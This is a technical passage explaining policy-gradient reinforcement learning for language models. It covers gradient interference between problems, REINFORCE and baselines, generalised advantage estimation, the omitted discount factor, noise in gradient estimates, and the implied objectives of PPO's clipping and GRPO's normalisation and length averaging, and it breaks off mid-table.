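Here g(x) is the gradient of the objective with respect to the logits at x, and S(x′) converts changes in the logits at x′ into changes in log-probabilities. The middle factor, K(x′, x), contains the dot products between the weight gradients of the logits at x′ and those at x. If these gradients are perpendicular, K is zero and the step doesn't change the log-probabilities at x′. *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022) derives the formula for supervised learning from a Taylor expansion and the chain rule. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies it to language models, but only to the first fragment of an answer, because whole sequences are more complex.

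Barzdukas and colleagues built a model in which this coupling is extreme. They first trained Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, to answer as either of two characters with about equal probability. "Alice" answered multiple-choice questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, while "Bob" did the reverse. The questions were the same under both labels. Reinforcement learning on label A alone raised accuracy on label A from 40 to 63 per cent and cut accuracy on label B from 40 per cent to zero, because the model had almost stopped answering as Bob. A model with 27 billion parameters showed the same pattern. Because the researchers planted the characters, the result shows that such coupling is possible, but not how common it is.

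Interference also appears without planted characters. *ReSI-Math* (2026) reports a run that trained the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B on one problem at a time. Retraining on an earlier problem raised the model's successes on it from 11 to 16 out of 16 attempts, but successes on a related family of problems fell from 64 to 23 out of 64. The score on a broader development set fell only from 78.1 to 75.0, so the damage was concentrated on related problems. Training on a single problem is an unusually harsh test, since a mixed batch would also contain gradients from the problems at risk.

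*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) finds a milder form in standard training on many problems. Average accuracy rose, but the share of problems the model solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. The paper attributes this to "negative interference", in which learning some problems lowers the probability of correct solutions to others.

Coupling can also help, and problems that lack it may be hard to learn. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) studied problems that three small models initially solved less than 10 per cent of the time. Between 17 and 30 per cent of these stayed below that level after training, even though the model had produced some correct answers to them during training. Neither supplying one correct answer in every group of eight nor removing the KL penalty fixed this.

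The gradients from correct answers were similar across easy problems, but those from the unlearned problems resembled neither each other nor the rest. Learning other problems therefore did little to help the model with the unlearned ones. This does not explain why the model failed to learn these problems from their own correct answers. One clue is that with longer training, the model suddenly learned some of them while its validation performance dropped, as if it could fit them only at the expense of others.

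### Training seen as motion in function space

The coupling formula describes training in function space, without referring to individual weights. K is called the empirical neural tangent kernel. If K stayed constant, the logits at every prompt would follow equations that depend only on K and the objective, and the network would behave like a linear model whose features are its initial gradients.

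According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), K stays nearly fixed in sufficiently wide networks with proper initialisation and small learning rates. The paper also cites a looser condition, that the relative influence of one input on others stays roughly stable, which Ren and Sutherland checked for language model fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning makes fairly small changes to a pretrained network, so a fixed kernel is more plausible there than in training from scratch. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) tested the idea on 14 language tasks. With prompt-based fine-tuning, the kernel equations could often describe the course of training on tasks where the kernel computed from the pretrained weights performed well. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) objects that earlier analyses only assumed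 the model stays close to its starting point, and shows that penalising movement away from the pretrained model can enforce this.

Some evidence suggests that the kernel changes during reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues found that the gradients of different problems were more spread out by step 50 of a run than at the start, and *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* reports that problems influence one another more as training proceeds. Zhao warns more generally that a theorem assuming nearly fixed features may explain why a wide network converges without explaining how networks learn new features.

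Even a fixed kernel would give weaker guarantees for expected reward than for supervised learning. The usual supervised losses are convex in the logits, so when the logits are linear in the weights, the loss is also convex in the weights and every local minimum is global. Expected reward is not concave in the logits, and making the logits linear in the weights does not change that.

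## Estimating the gradient from samples

The softmax gradient in the three-answer example is a sum over every possible answer. A language model has far too many possible answers to compute this sum, and the rules governing a robot's surroundings may be unknown. Training programs therefore run the policy, record the rewards and estimate the gradient from those samples.

### The score-function identity

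The gradient of the expected reward is Σ r(y) ∇π(y), where ∇ stands for the slope with respect to every weight. Sampling cannot estimate this sum directly, because the sum does not weight each answer by its probability. The rule for differentiating a logarithm, ∇log π(y) = ∇π(y)/π(y), supplies the missing weight:

∇J = Σ r(y) ∇π(y) = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y)

The right-hand side is the average of r(y) ∇log π(y) over the policy's own answers. The vector ∇log π(y), which statisticians call the score function, is the direction in weight space that raises the probability of answer y fastest. REINFORCE, a method that Ronald Williams published in 1992, draws N answers and computes

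ĝ = (1/N) Σ r(y_i) ∇log π(y_i)

This estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over all possible batches equals ∇J. The program needs only the value of the reward, not its slope, so the reward can come from a person or an answer checker.

When the logits are the parameters, the score function for an answer is 1 in that answer's place and 0 elsewhere, minus the list of probabilities. A single sample from the base model then gives one of three estimates:

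| Answer drawn | Chance | Estimated slope for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0, 0, 0 |
| B | 0.09 | −0.450, 0.455, −0.005 |
| C | 0.01 | −0.900, −0.090, 0.990 |
| Weighted average | | −0.0495, 0.0401, 0.0095 |

The estimates average to the exact gradient, but nine samples in ten give an estimate of zero, and the rest give one about 10 or 20 times too long. About 43 per cent of batches of eight contain only As and so leave the network unchanged.

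### Tasks with many steps

In a task with many steps, one run from start to finish is an episode, τ: a state s_0, an action a_0, the next state s_1, and so on. Its probability is a product of three kinds of factor: the chance of the starting state, the policy's probability for each action, and the environment's probability for each next state. The gradient follows in four steps:

1. Apply the identity to whole episodes. ∇J is the average of R(τ) ∇log p(τ), where R(τ) is the total reward and p(τ) is the episode's probability.
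2. Take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. The starting state and the environment do not depend on θ, so their terms vanish, and ∇log p(τ) = Σ_t ∇log π(a_t | s_t).
3. For each action, count only the rewards from that moment on. An action cannot change earlier rewards, so dropping them leaves the average the same.
4. Replace those later rewards with their average, Q(s_t, a_t), which is the expected reward from taking action a_t in state s_t and following the policy afterwards.

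The result is the policy gradient theorem:

∇J = E[ Σ_t Q(s_t, a_t) ∇log π(a_t | s_t) ]

Here E is the average over episodes that the current policy produces. Changing the policy also changes which states it visits, but the formula needs no derivative of the visit frequencies because Q already includes an action's effect on everything that follows.

For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. The reward often arrives only at the end, and REINFORCE then multiplies every token's score function by the same number, even if a single step decided whether the answer was right.

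### Subtracting a baseline

A baseline is a number b(s) that the program subtracts from the reward before multiplying by the score function. It may depend on the state but not on the sampled action. On average the subtracted term is zero, because the probabilities always sum to 1:

Σ π(a | s) b(s) ∇log π(a | s) = b(s) ∇ Σ π(a | s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

The estimate therefore stays unbiased for any such b. Its variance, the average squared distance from the true gradient, does depend on b. For one sample in the example:

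| Baseline | Variance |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0507 |
| Average reward, 0.055 | 0.0412 |
| Best constant, 0.504 | 0.0044 |

If every reward were 10 higher, the true gradient would be the same, but the variance without a baseline would be about 20. Subtracting the new average reward would bring the variance back to 0.0412.

The average reward is the usual choice of constant. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026) note in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* that it minimises the variance only under certain conditions. The example does not meet them. The best constant is an average of the rewards, each weighted by the squared length of its score function. That length is tiny for A, which the policy already gives 90 per cent of the time, so the best constant depends mostly on B and C.

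A program can estimate the average reward for a prompt by sampling several answers. Lambert describes the leave-one-out version, in which the baseline for each answer is the mean reward of the others. If the mean includes the answer's own reward, as GRPO's group average does, the baseline depends on that answer. Gong and colleagues show that, with G answers per prompt, this only multiplies the expected gradient by (G − 1)/G and doesn't change its direction.

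### Critics and generalised advantage estimation

PPO usually gets its baseline from a critic, a second network that learns to predict V(s), the expected reward from state s onward. If the critic serves only as a baseline, its errors make the gradient estimate noisier but don't bias it.

The program can also use the critic in place of rewards that have not yet arrived, which is called bootstrapping. The simplest such estimate of an action's advantage is

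δ_t = r_t + γ V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

where γ is the discount factor on later rewards. This estimate has low variance because it includes the luck of one step instead of a whole episode. But if the critic overrates the next state by 0.2, the estimate is too high by 0.2γ in every sample, and a larger batch cannot correct it.

Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) lets the engineer choose how far to trust the critic:

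Â_t = δ_t + γλ δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + …

The advantage is just the one-step estimate at λ = 0, while at λ = 1 the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the rewards that followed minus V(s_t). For values in between, the full run of actual rewards has a weight of λⁿ⁻¹, where n is the number of remaining steps. With λ = 0.95 and 1,000 fragments to go, that weight is below 10⁻²², so the advantage of the first fragment depends almost entirely on the critic. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* by setting λ = 1 − 1/(αH), where H is the length of the episode. At α = 0.5, the actual rewards keep a weight of at least about 14 per cent in long episodes.

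### The missing discount factor

A discounted objective multiplies the reward at step t by γ^t. Its gradient is

∇J_γ = E[ Σ_t γ^t Q_γ(s_t, a_t) ∇log π(a_t | s_t) ]

In the gradient, Q_γ discounts the rewards that follow an action, and the outer factor γ^t gives less weight to states late in the episode. Most programs include the first discount and leave out the second. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, examined the eight policy gradient algorithms in Stable Baselines, a popular code library. All eight omit the outer factor, and only one of the original papers mentions the omission.

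Omitting the factor γ^t is understandable, because at γ = 0.99 it is about 0.007 by step 500, so a program that included it would learn very little from late states. But Nota and Thomas prove that the update without it need not be the gradient of any function, so there may be no objective that it maximises.

Their proof uses a task with two states and a separate parameter for each. In the first state, action 1 leads to the second state and action 2 ends the episode. In the second, action 1 earns a reward of 1 and action 2 earns nothing. Write p₁ and p₂ for the probabilities of action 1 in the two states, and p₁′ and p₂′ for their slopes with respect to their own parameters. The update without the outer factor has two components:

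- for the first parameter, γ p₁′ p₂
- for the second parameter, p₁ p₂′

For the gradient of any smooth function, the derivative of the first component with respect to the second parameter equals the derivative of the second component with respect to the first. Here these derivatives are γ p₁′ p₂′ and p₁′ p₂′, which differ whenever γ is below 1. The correct discounted gradient has a γ in both components, and the undiscounted gradient has no γ in either.

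An update that is not a gradient can still lead to a useful policy, so Nota and Thomas also construct a task in which the update leads to the worst possible policy. A single parameter sets the probability p of choosing action 1 in every state, and γ is 0.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in the first state | +1 | −1 |
| Reward in the second state | −2 | +2 |
| Later reward, fixed by the choice in the second state | +100 | −100 |

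Always choosing action 1 earns 99 in total, and always choosing action 2 earns −99. Action 1 is also better under the discounted objective, which at γ = 0 counts only the first reward.

With γ = 0, Q is just the immediate reward. Each state contributes p(1 − p) times the difference between its two immediate rewards:

1. The first state contributes 2p(1 − p), which favours action 1.
2. The second state contributes −4p(1 − p), which favours action 2.
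3. Later states contribute nothing, because actions there do not affect the reward.

The total is −2p(1 − p), which is negative for every p between 0 and 1. The updates therefore push p towards 0, and the policy approaches the worst return under both objectives, even though every update is exact. Including the outer factor would multiply the second state's contribution by zero and leave 2p(1 − p), which is positive, as is the undiscounted gradient, 198p(1 − p). The faulty update has the wrong sign because it gives the second state full weight but omits the reward of 100 that depends on the choice made there.

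Few real tasks use γ = 0, but Nota and Thomas state that similar examples exist at 0.99 or higher when episodes are long. The counterexample also depends on the shared parameter. *Analysis of On-policy Policy Gradient Methods under the Distribution Mismatch* (2025) proves that the same update reaches the global optimum when a softmax policy has separate logits for each state. Networks share weights between states, so this proof does not cover them. The counterexample also does not establish how PPO as a whole behaves. In a revision of October 2026, Nota and Thomas stress that PPO's loss on a fixed batch does have a gradient, and that their theorem concerns the expected update as the policy and its data change together.

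Practitioners mostly reply that they judge a policy by its undiscounted reward and use γ to reduce variance, not to define the objective. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (Nota, 2022) supports this view by showing that the faulty update equals the undiscounted gradient plus an error of at most a constant times 1 − γ. If γ rises towards 1 fast enough as the step size shrinks, the gradient of the undiscounted objective converges to zero. The bound offers limited reassurance at a fixed γ of 0.99, because its constant grows with the number of states and the length of the episode.

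Experiments also favour the practice. In *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020) trained PPO on simulated robots with five values of the critic's γ and judged it by undiscounted reward. The best value was always below 1. Lower variance seems to be only part of the reason. When they gave the critic extra sampled transitions, which should reduce noise, performance fell sharply in four of six tasks at γ = 1 but roughly held up at γ = 0.99. They concluded that discounted values are easier for networks to learn. But in tasks where the reward changed sign partway through an episode, the version with the outer factor did better on the discounted objective.

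The fault does not arise in most language model training. Lambert explains that practitioners there set γ = 1, which makes the outer factor 1 at every step.

### How close the estimates come

In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) measured the quality of gradient estimates in PPO and its predecessor TRPO (trust region policy optimisation). They used Humanoid, Walker2d and Hopper, tasks in which simulated robots learn to walk or hop. They compared estimates from about 2,000 state-action pairs, a usual batch at the time, with a reference gradient from ten million pairs. They measured agreement by the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Agreement was poor, and the cosine was sometimes zero or negative.

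The critic's predictions were off by about 50 per cent, and using them as a baseline reduced the variance only a little. Even so, agents trained without a baseline earned almost ten times less reward, so a small improvement in each estimate can matter a lot over a whole run. Ilyas and colleagues also compared PPO's surrogate loss with the actual reward for weights near the current ones. The two often did not match, so a step that improved the surrogate did not reliably improve the reward.

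When a network has many weights, a gradient estimate can be useful even if its cosine with the true gradient is near zero. Two random directions in a space of 10,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.01 in size, so an estimate with a cosine of 0.1 is far better than a random guess.

Wei and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2026, with a reference gradient from about two million episodes. They describe each estimator by two numbers. The alignment c is the cosine between the estimator's average and the true gradient, so bias lowers it. The noise scale ν is the variance of a single-episode estimate divided by the squared length of the average estimate. For a batch of B episodes, the expected cosine is then approximately

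c / √(1 + ν/B)

In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, this formula matched the measured cosines with a median error of 0.003. The noise scale without a critic rose from 144 for episodes of 5 steps to 4,032 for episodes of 200 steps. In the three-answer example it is about 10, with the average reward as the baseline. For an unbiased estimator, where c = 1, the formula gives these cosines:

| Episodes per batch | 5 steps (ν = 144) | 200 steps (ν = 4,032) |
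|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| 1,024 | 0.94 | 0.45 |
| 4,096 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| 65,536 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

A batch of 2,000 state-action pairs would contain only ten of the longer episodes, for which the formula gives about 0.05. This is consistent with the poor agreement that Ilyas and colleagues found, although the tasks differ and Wei and colleagues gave the reward only at the end of each episode, which makes the estimates noisier. Poor agreement therefore results from batch size and episode length, and larger batches can largely remove it.

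In newer measurements on HalfCheetah, PPO's estimates had a lower noise scale than GRPO's in 66 of 90 comparisons, but their alignment was always lower. With heavy bootstrapping, the loss of alignment grew as training went on. A critic should therefore help most with small batches, and training runs on language models fit this prediction. On mathematics problems, the best version of PPO beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points with batches of 4 and 16 answers, while GRPO tied or led with 1,024 or more. For agents working in a computer terminal, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at the two smaller batch sizes and tied at 2,048, though each setting had only one training run. The critics in these runs had access to reference solutions or the hidden tests, which are unavailable in many applications.

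Wei and colleagues did not measure gradients in their language models, but other evidence suggests that gradient estimates for language models are noisy too. *GradAlign* (2026) scored training problems by the cosine between their gradients and the gradient on a validation set, then repeated the scoring with fresh samples. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.30 with 32 answers per problem, 0.49 with 128 and 0.79 with 512. The correlation measures repeatability, not agreement with the true gradient, but scores that change so much between repeats cannot all be accurate.

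Gong and colleagues split the noise in a language model's gradient, measured as squared error, into a part due to the choice of prompts and a part due to the choice of answers. Their estimates for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, imply that with eight answers per prompt the choice of prompts causes about 2 per cent of the error. On a simpler task, converting numbers between bases, it causes about half. They computed these figures from the last four of the network's 28 layers, so the split for the whole network could differ.

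### Why noisy steps can still improve a policy

A step in direction ĝ raises J, to a first approximation, by the step size η times the dot product of ĝ and the true gradient g. If ĝ is unbiased, this gain averages η‖g‖², which is positive however noisy the estimate. The cost of noise comes from curvature. If L is the fastest rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move, the expected improvement is at least

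η‖g‖² − ½ L η² ‖g‖² (1 + ν/B)

The first term is proportional to η and the second to η², so a small enough step improves the policy on average. The best step size for this bound is 1/(L(1 + ν/B)), which guarantees 1/(1 + ν/B) of the improvement that an exact gradient would. For 200-step episodes of HalfCheetah in batches of 64, that fraction is 1/64. Training can still succeed, but it needs far more steps. Since the weights move little at each step, the errors of successive batches partly cancel, much as they would within one large batch, although bias does not.

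The same bound shows when noise stops progress. Near a point where the slope is zero, g shrinks, and unless the variance shrinks with it, ν grows without limit. *SPEED-RL* (2025) applies this reasoning to individual prompts. If the model always or never solves a prompt, the gradient for that prompt is exactly zero, so the program can drop it and sample other prompts instead.

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) prove in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* that one sample per step is enough to approach the optimum when the policy is a softmax with a separate logit for each answer. The gradient estimates are unbiased, their average squared length never exceeds 2, and the probability of falling short of the optimum by any fixed amount or more tends to zero as training continues. The proof assumes that the same answer always receives the same reward.

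The natural gradient was faster than the ordinary gradient in the example when both were exact, but it is the worse choice when they are estimated from samples. With one sample, an unbiased natural step adds η r/π to the logit of the sampled answer, which is very large for rare answers. Suppose the first sample from the base model is B. At step size 1, the ordinary gradient raises B from 9 to about 20 per cent, and C from 1 to about 1.4 per cent. The natural gradient adds 5.6 to B's logit, which raises B to 96 per cent and cuts C to 0.04 per cent. The policy will now rarely sample C, and each further sample of B makes C rarer still. Mei and colleagues prove that, when all rewards are positive, this process has a positive probability of settling permanently on any one of the answers, including the worst.

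## The losses that are coded: PPO, GRPO and DPO

A gradient estimate from samples is unbiased only for the policy that produced them. After one step the policy has changed, so strict REINFORCE discards the batch and draws another. PPO and GRPO take several steps on each batch, which requires a different formula. DPO learns from recorded comparisons and draws no samples during training. All three methods differentiate a function other than J.

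### PPO: from an identity to a clipped ratio

PPO's stated objective is expected total reward. Its loss descends from an identity that Kakade and Langford published in 2002. For any two policies π_old and π,

J(π) = J(π_old) + Σ_s d_π(s) Σ_a π(a | s) A_old(s, a)

Here A_old(s, a) is the advantage of action a under the old policy, and d_π(s) is how often π visits state s, with later visits discounted by γ. The identity is exact, but a program can learn d_π only by running the new policy. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, use the old policy's visits instead:

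L(π) = J(π_old) + Σ_s d_old(s) Σ_a π(a | s) A_old(s, a)

At π = π_old, L has the same value and slope as J, but further away it can be a very poor estimate of J. Suppose a policy writes two words, each of which is X with probability p and Y otherwise, and earns 1 if the words differ. Then J = 2p(1 − p), which peaks at p = 0.5. Starting from p = 0.25, L is 0.375 + (p − 0.25), which keeps rising until p = 1, where L is 1.125, more than the largest possible reward, and J is zero.

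Schulman and colleagues proved a limit on this error:

J(π) ≥ L(π) − 4γ A_max α² / (1 − γ)²

A_max is the largest absolute value of the advantage. α is the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any state, where that distance is half the sum of the absolute changes in the action probabilities. If a step raises the right-hand side above J(π_old), it must improve J.

The bound can guarantee an improvement only for very small steps. At γ = 0.99, the penalty is 39,600 A_max α², while L can exceed J(π_old) by at most 200 A_max α, so α must be below about 0.005.

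To take larger steps, TRPO replaces the penalty with a limit on the KL divergence between the old and new policies. It limits the average divergence over visited states instead of the divergence at the worst state, and estimates everything from samples. The theorem does not cover the resulting algorithm, although Schulman and colleagues found that the algorithm tended to improve policies steadily. The bound remains a common starting point. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), for example, uses it to motivate losses for language models.

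PPO drops the limit and changes the loss. Let ρ = π_θ(a | s) / π_old(a | s) be the probability ratio for a sampled action, and  its estimated advantage. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, maximise the batch average of

min( ρ Â, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â )

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) writes out the gradient, and at the usual ε = 0.2 each sample has this effect:

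| Ratio ρ | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | raises ρ | no gradient |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | raises ρ | lowers ρ |
| Above 1.2 | no gradient | lowers ρ |

With a ratio ρ of 1.3 and an advantage of 1, the unclipped term is 1.3 and the clipped term is 1.2, so the minimum is 1.2. A small change in ρ leaves the minimum at 1.2, so the slope is zero. The same is true at a ratio of 4, so the minimum provides no gradient to move the ratio back towards 1.

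The clip also has no effect on the first step, because every ratio is exactly 1 when that step's gradient is computed. In the three-answer example, the step from a single sampled B raised B's probability from 9 to about 20 per cent, a ratio of 2.2, and the clip would not have prevented this.

Ratios can also keep moving after they leave the range. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) attributes this to the gradients of other samples, which change the same weights, and to momentum, which carries earlier gradients forward. Over a million samples, the condition for this drift held 25 to 45 per cent of the time, depending on the task. Ratios above 4 occurred on almost all tasks.

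The policies could be far apart even if every sampled ratio stayed in range, because the ratio covers only the sampled action. If the base model samples A and the policy moves to (0.90, 0.10, 0), A's ratio is exactly 1 but KL(π_old‖π) is infinite. Wang and colleagues replaced the flat part of the loss with a term that pulls the policy back when the KL divergence grows too large, and reported faster learning and higher rewards.

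### How much PPO owes to its implementation

The original experiments by Schulman and colleagues suggested that the clip was decisive. They tested several losses on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best run got 1. The average score was 0.82 with a clip of 0.2, at most 0.74 with a KL penalty, and −0.39 with neither. The last figure was negative because of one task, HalfCheetah.

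Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, came to a different view. They identified nine choices in the standard PPO code that the original paper barely mentions or omits, such as reward scaling, the initial weights and a falling learning rate. They then trained at least 80 agents for each average reward below:

| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
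|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, standard code | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without the extra choices | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with the extra choices | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without the clip, extra choices tuned | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

The extra choices raised PPO's reward by 17 to 20 per cent and TRPO's by 9 to 76 per cent. TRPO with these choices beat standard PPO on Humanoid. Removing the clip lowered PPO's reward by 13 per cent on Walker2d and 6 per cent on Hopper, but did not lower it on Humanoid.

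The last row overstates how well the version without a clip does against PPO, because Engstrom and colleagues searched for its best set of extra choices but gave PPO the standard set. Learning rates may explain why the 2017 result was so different. In the later experiments, the best rates without the clip were 5 to 7.5 times lower than PPO's. A low learning rate also limits how far the policy moves, so it can partly replace the clip, but the 2017 comparison did not retune the learning rate.

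Some of these choices change the objective as well as how it is optimised. Dividing every reward by the same number leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but limiting rewards to between −10 and 10, another of the nine choices, can change it, because a reward of 50 then counts the same as a reward of 10.

Later work supports the claim in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that "the implementation is part of the algorithm". *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) found in more than 250,000 experiments on five control tasks that, to its authors' surprise, the initial distribution of actions had an important effect. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (Hundal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested five PPO codebases on 56 games. Three reached superhuman scores in half of their trials, and the other two in less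 than 15 per cent. The researchers traced the differences mainly to the code. When they used a different codebase to repeat an earlier study of another algorithm, two of that study's three conclusions reversed.

### GRPO: dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO, which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1, has no critic. For each prompt, the program draws a group of answers and gives every word fragment of answer i the advantage

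Â_i = (r_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, then applies PPO's clipped ratio, often with a KL penalty. The stated objective is expected reward, minus any penalty. Neither the subtraction nor the division changes the direction of a prompt's expected gradient, but the division changes how much each prompt counts.

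Suppose rewards are 0 or 1 and p is the probability of a correct answer. In a large group the standard deviation of the rewards is √(p(1 − p)), so the average update for the prompt, before any clipping, is ∇p / √(p(1 − p)). This is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p, which *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* derives as the implied objective. Rejection sampling averages over the correct answers only, which amounts to dividing by p, so its average update is ∇p / p, the gradient of log p.

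The weight on ∇p shows which prompts each method favours. The paper's exact formulas also give the weights for small groups:

| | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, very large groups | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| Rejection sampling, very large groups | 100 | 2 | 1 |
| Rejection sampling, groups of 8 | 7.7 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

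GRPO therefore emphasises both very hard and very easy prompts, while rejection sampling emphasises only the hard ones. Sampling answers in groups of eight greatly weakens this emphasis. At p = 0.01, most groups contain no correct answer, and neither method learns from those groups.

For a given prompt, GRPO gives more weight to the rarer outcome. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025), the advantage is √((1 − p)/p) for a correct answer and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a wrong one, where p is the probability of a correct answer. At p = 0.1 these are 3 and −1/3, and at p = 0.9 they are 1/3 and −3.

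The three implied objectives share an optimum if the network can reach p = 1 on every prompt, but their optima can differ when prompts compete. Suppose a network cannot distinguish three questions with different correct answers, and training asks them 40, 30 and 30 per cent of the time. The network can only choose how to divide its probability among the three answers:

| Implied objective | Best division | Average success |
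|---|---|---|
| p (expected reward) | 1, 0, 0 | 0.40 |
| arcsin √p (GRPO) | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.38 |
| log p (rejection sampling) | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.34 |

A GRPO run that found the exact optimum of its implied objective would still have a suboptimality gap of 0.02 on the stated objective. For rejection sampling, the gap would be 0.06. But the network would answer every question correctly some of the time. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of the transformations to plain expected reward, but warn that their practical effect over many questions is hard to guess.

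### GRPO with a KL penalty

With a KL penalty, GRPO and the stated objective have different optima even for one prompt and a fully flexible policy. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, looked for stationary policies, meaning those that GRPO's objective would leave unchanged when they also supply the samples. For large groups, and ignoring the clip, such a policy satisfies

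π(y) = π_0(y) / ( 1 − (r(y) − r̄) / (βσ) )

where r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the reward under π itself. The tilted distribution has an exponential in place of this fraction.

In the three-answer example at β = 0.25, the two policies are far apart:

| | A | B | C | Expected reward | Penalised objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.055 |
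| Tilted distribution | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.416 | 0.187 |
| GRPO's stationary policy | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.945 | −0.081 |

By the objective that the training is supposed to maximise, GRPO's stationary policy is worse than the base model.

The difference has two causes. First, when the policy is stationary, the penalty term in GRPO's code has the gradient of the forward KL, not the reverse KL. That alone would put C at 0.73. Second, dividing by σ changes the effective penalty strength from β to βσ, which shrinks as the policy concentrates on one answer. Here σ is about 0.22, so the effective β is 0.056 instead of 0.25.

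Vojnovic and Yun show that when there are only two possible answers, the better one has a probability of at least 1/(1 + β²). At β = 0.04, which they cite as the default in a popular training library, this bound is 99.8 per cent. It holds however small the difference in reward and however rare the better answer was in the base model, as long as its probability there was not zero. By contrast, if the base probability is 1 per cent and the rewards differ by 0.1, the tilted distribution at the same β gives the better answer only 11 per cent of the time.

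Correcting the penalty's gradient and removing the division by σ restores the tilted distribution. Mroueh analysed correcting the penalty but keeping the division by σ, for rewards of 0 or 1. Each round's optimum is then a tilt of the base model, but the strength of the tilt depends on the previous round's success rate. Under mild assumptions, the success rate converges to a fixed point above the base model's. If the base model succeeds 10 per cent of the time and β = 1, the fixed point is about 45 per cent, compared with 23 per cent at the optimum of the stated objective.

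These results describe the policy that exact maximisation would produce, not the one a finite run produces. They also matter less for mathematics and code, where engineers often drop the KL penalty. Without it, any policy that always answers correctly is optimal for both objectives.

### Dividing by answer length

The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens (word fragments), and the gradient of expected reward uses the whole sum. GRPO's usual loss instead averages over the tokens in each answer, which divides the answer's contribution by its length T. If we ignore GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, a correct answer to a prompt with success rate p is weighted by (1 − p)/T and a wrong one by −p/T.

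The loss therefore favours short answers among the correct ones and long answers among the wrong ones. A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens receives a tenth of the penalty of one of 100 tokens, although both have a stated reward of zero. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) adds that high accuracy pushes answers to be shorter and low accuracy pushes them to be longer. It describes the effect as modest in GRPO but stronger in GSPO, a variant that computes one ratio for the whole answer.

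Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found the same division in all five open-source PPO codebases they checked, although PPO's published formula does not include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every text block has the same length and the division is harmless.

Their alternative, Dr. GRPO, removes the divisions by length and by standard deviation. In a test on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, training with ordinary GRPO kept lengthening the model's answers after the reward had nearly stopped rising. Training with Dr. GRPO did not, and it produced much shorter wrong answers on benchmarks, with similar accuracy. This experiment suggests that the loss caused part of the growth in answer length, which researchers had often interpreted as a sign of developing reasoning skill. However, *A First-Principles Derivation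 of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that removing both divisions makes the gradient noisier.

The size of the problem depends on the model. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that training with per-answer averaging was unstable on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, whose answers to the same prompt varied widely in length. Training was stable on a similarly sized model that had already learned to write long solutions and whose answer lengths varied less.

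Another common rule averages the loss over all the tokens in a group. Within a group, its gradient differs from the gradient of expected reward only by a common factor, because both sum over tokens. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) object in *Balanced Aggregation* that wrong answers get more total weight than correct ones if they are longer. The gradient of expected reward has the same property, so this is not a bias relative to J.

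Their own rule averages over tokens separately for the answers with positive and negative advantages, then weights the two averages by the number of answers. It departs from the gradient of J but may still train better. They compared the three rules on two models and two sets of training problems. Average accuracy on six benchmarks at the end of training, in per cent, was:

| Model and training set | Per answer | Per token | Balanced |
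|---|---|---|---|
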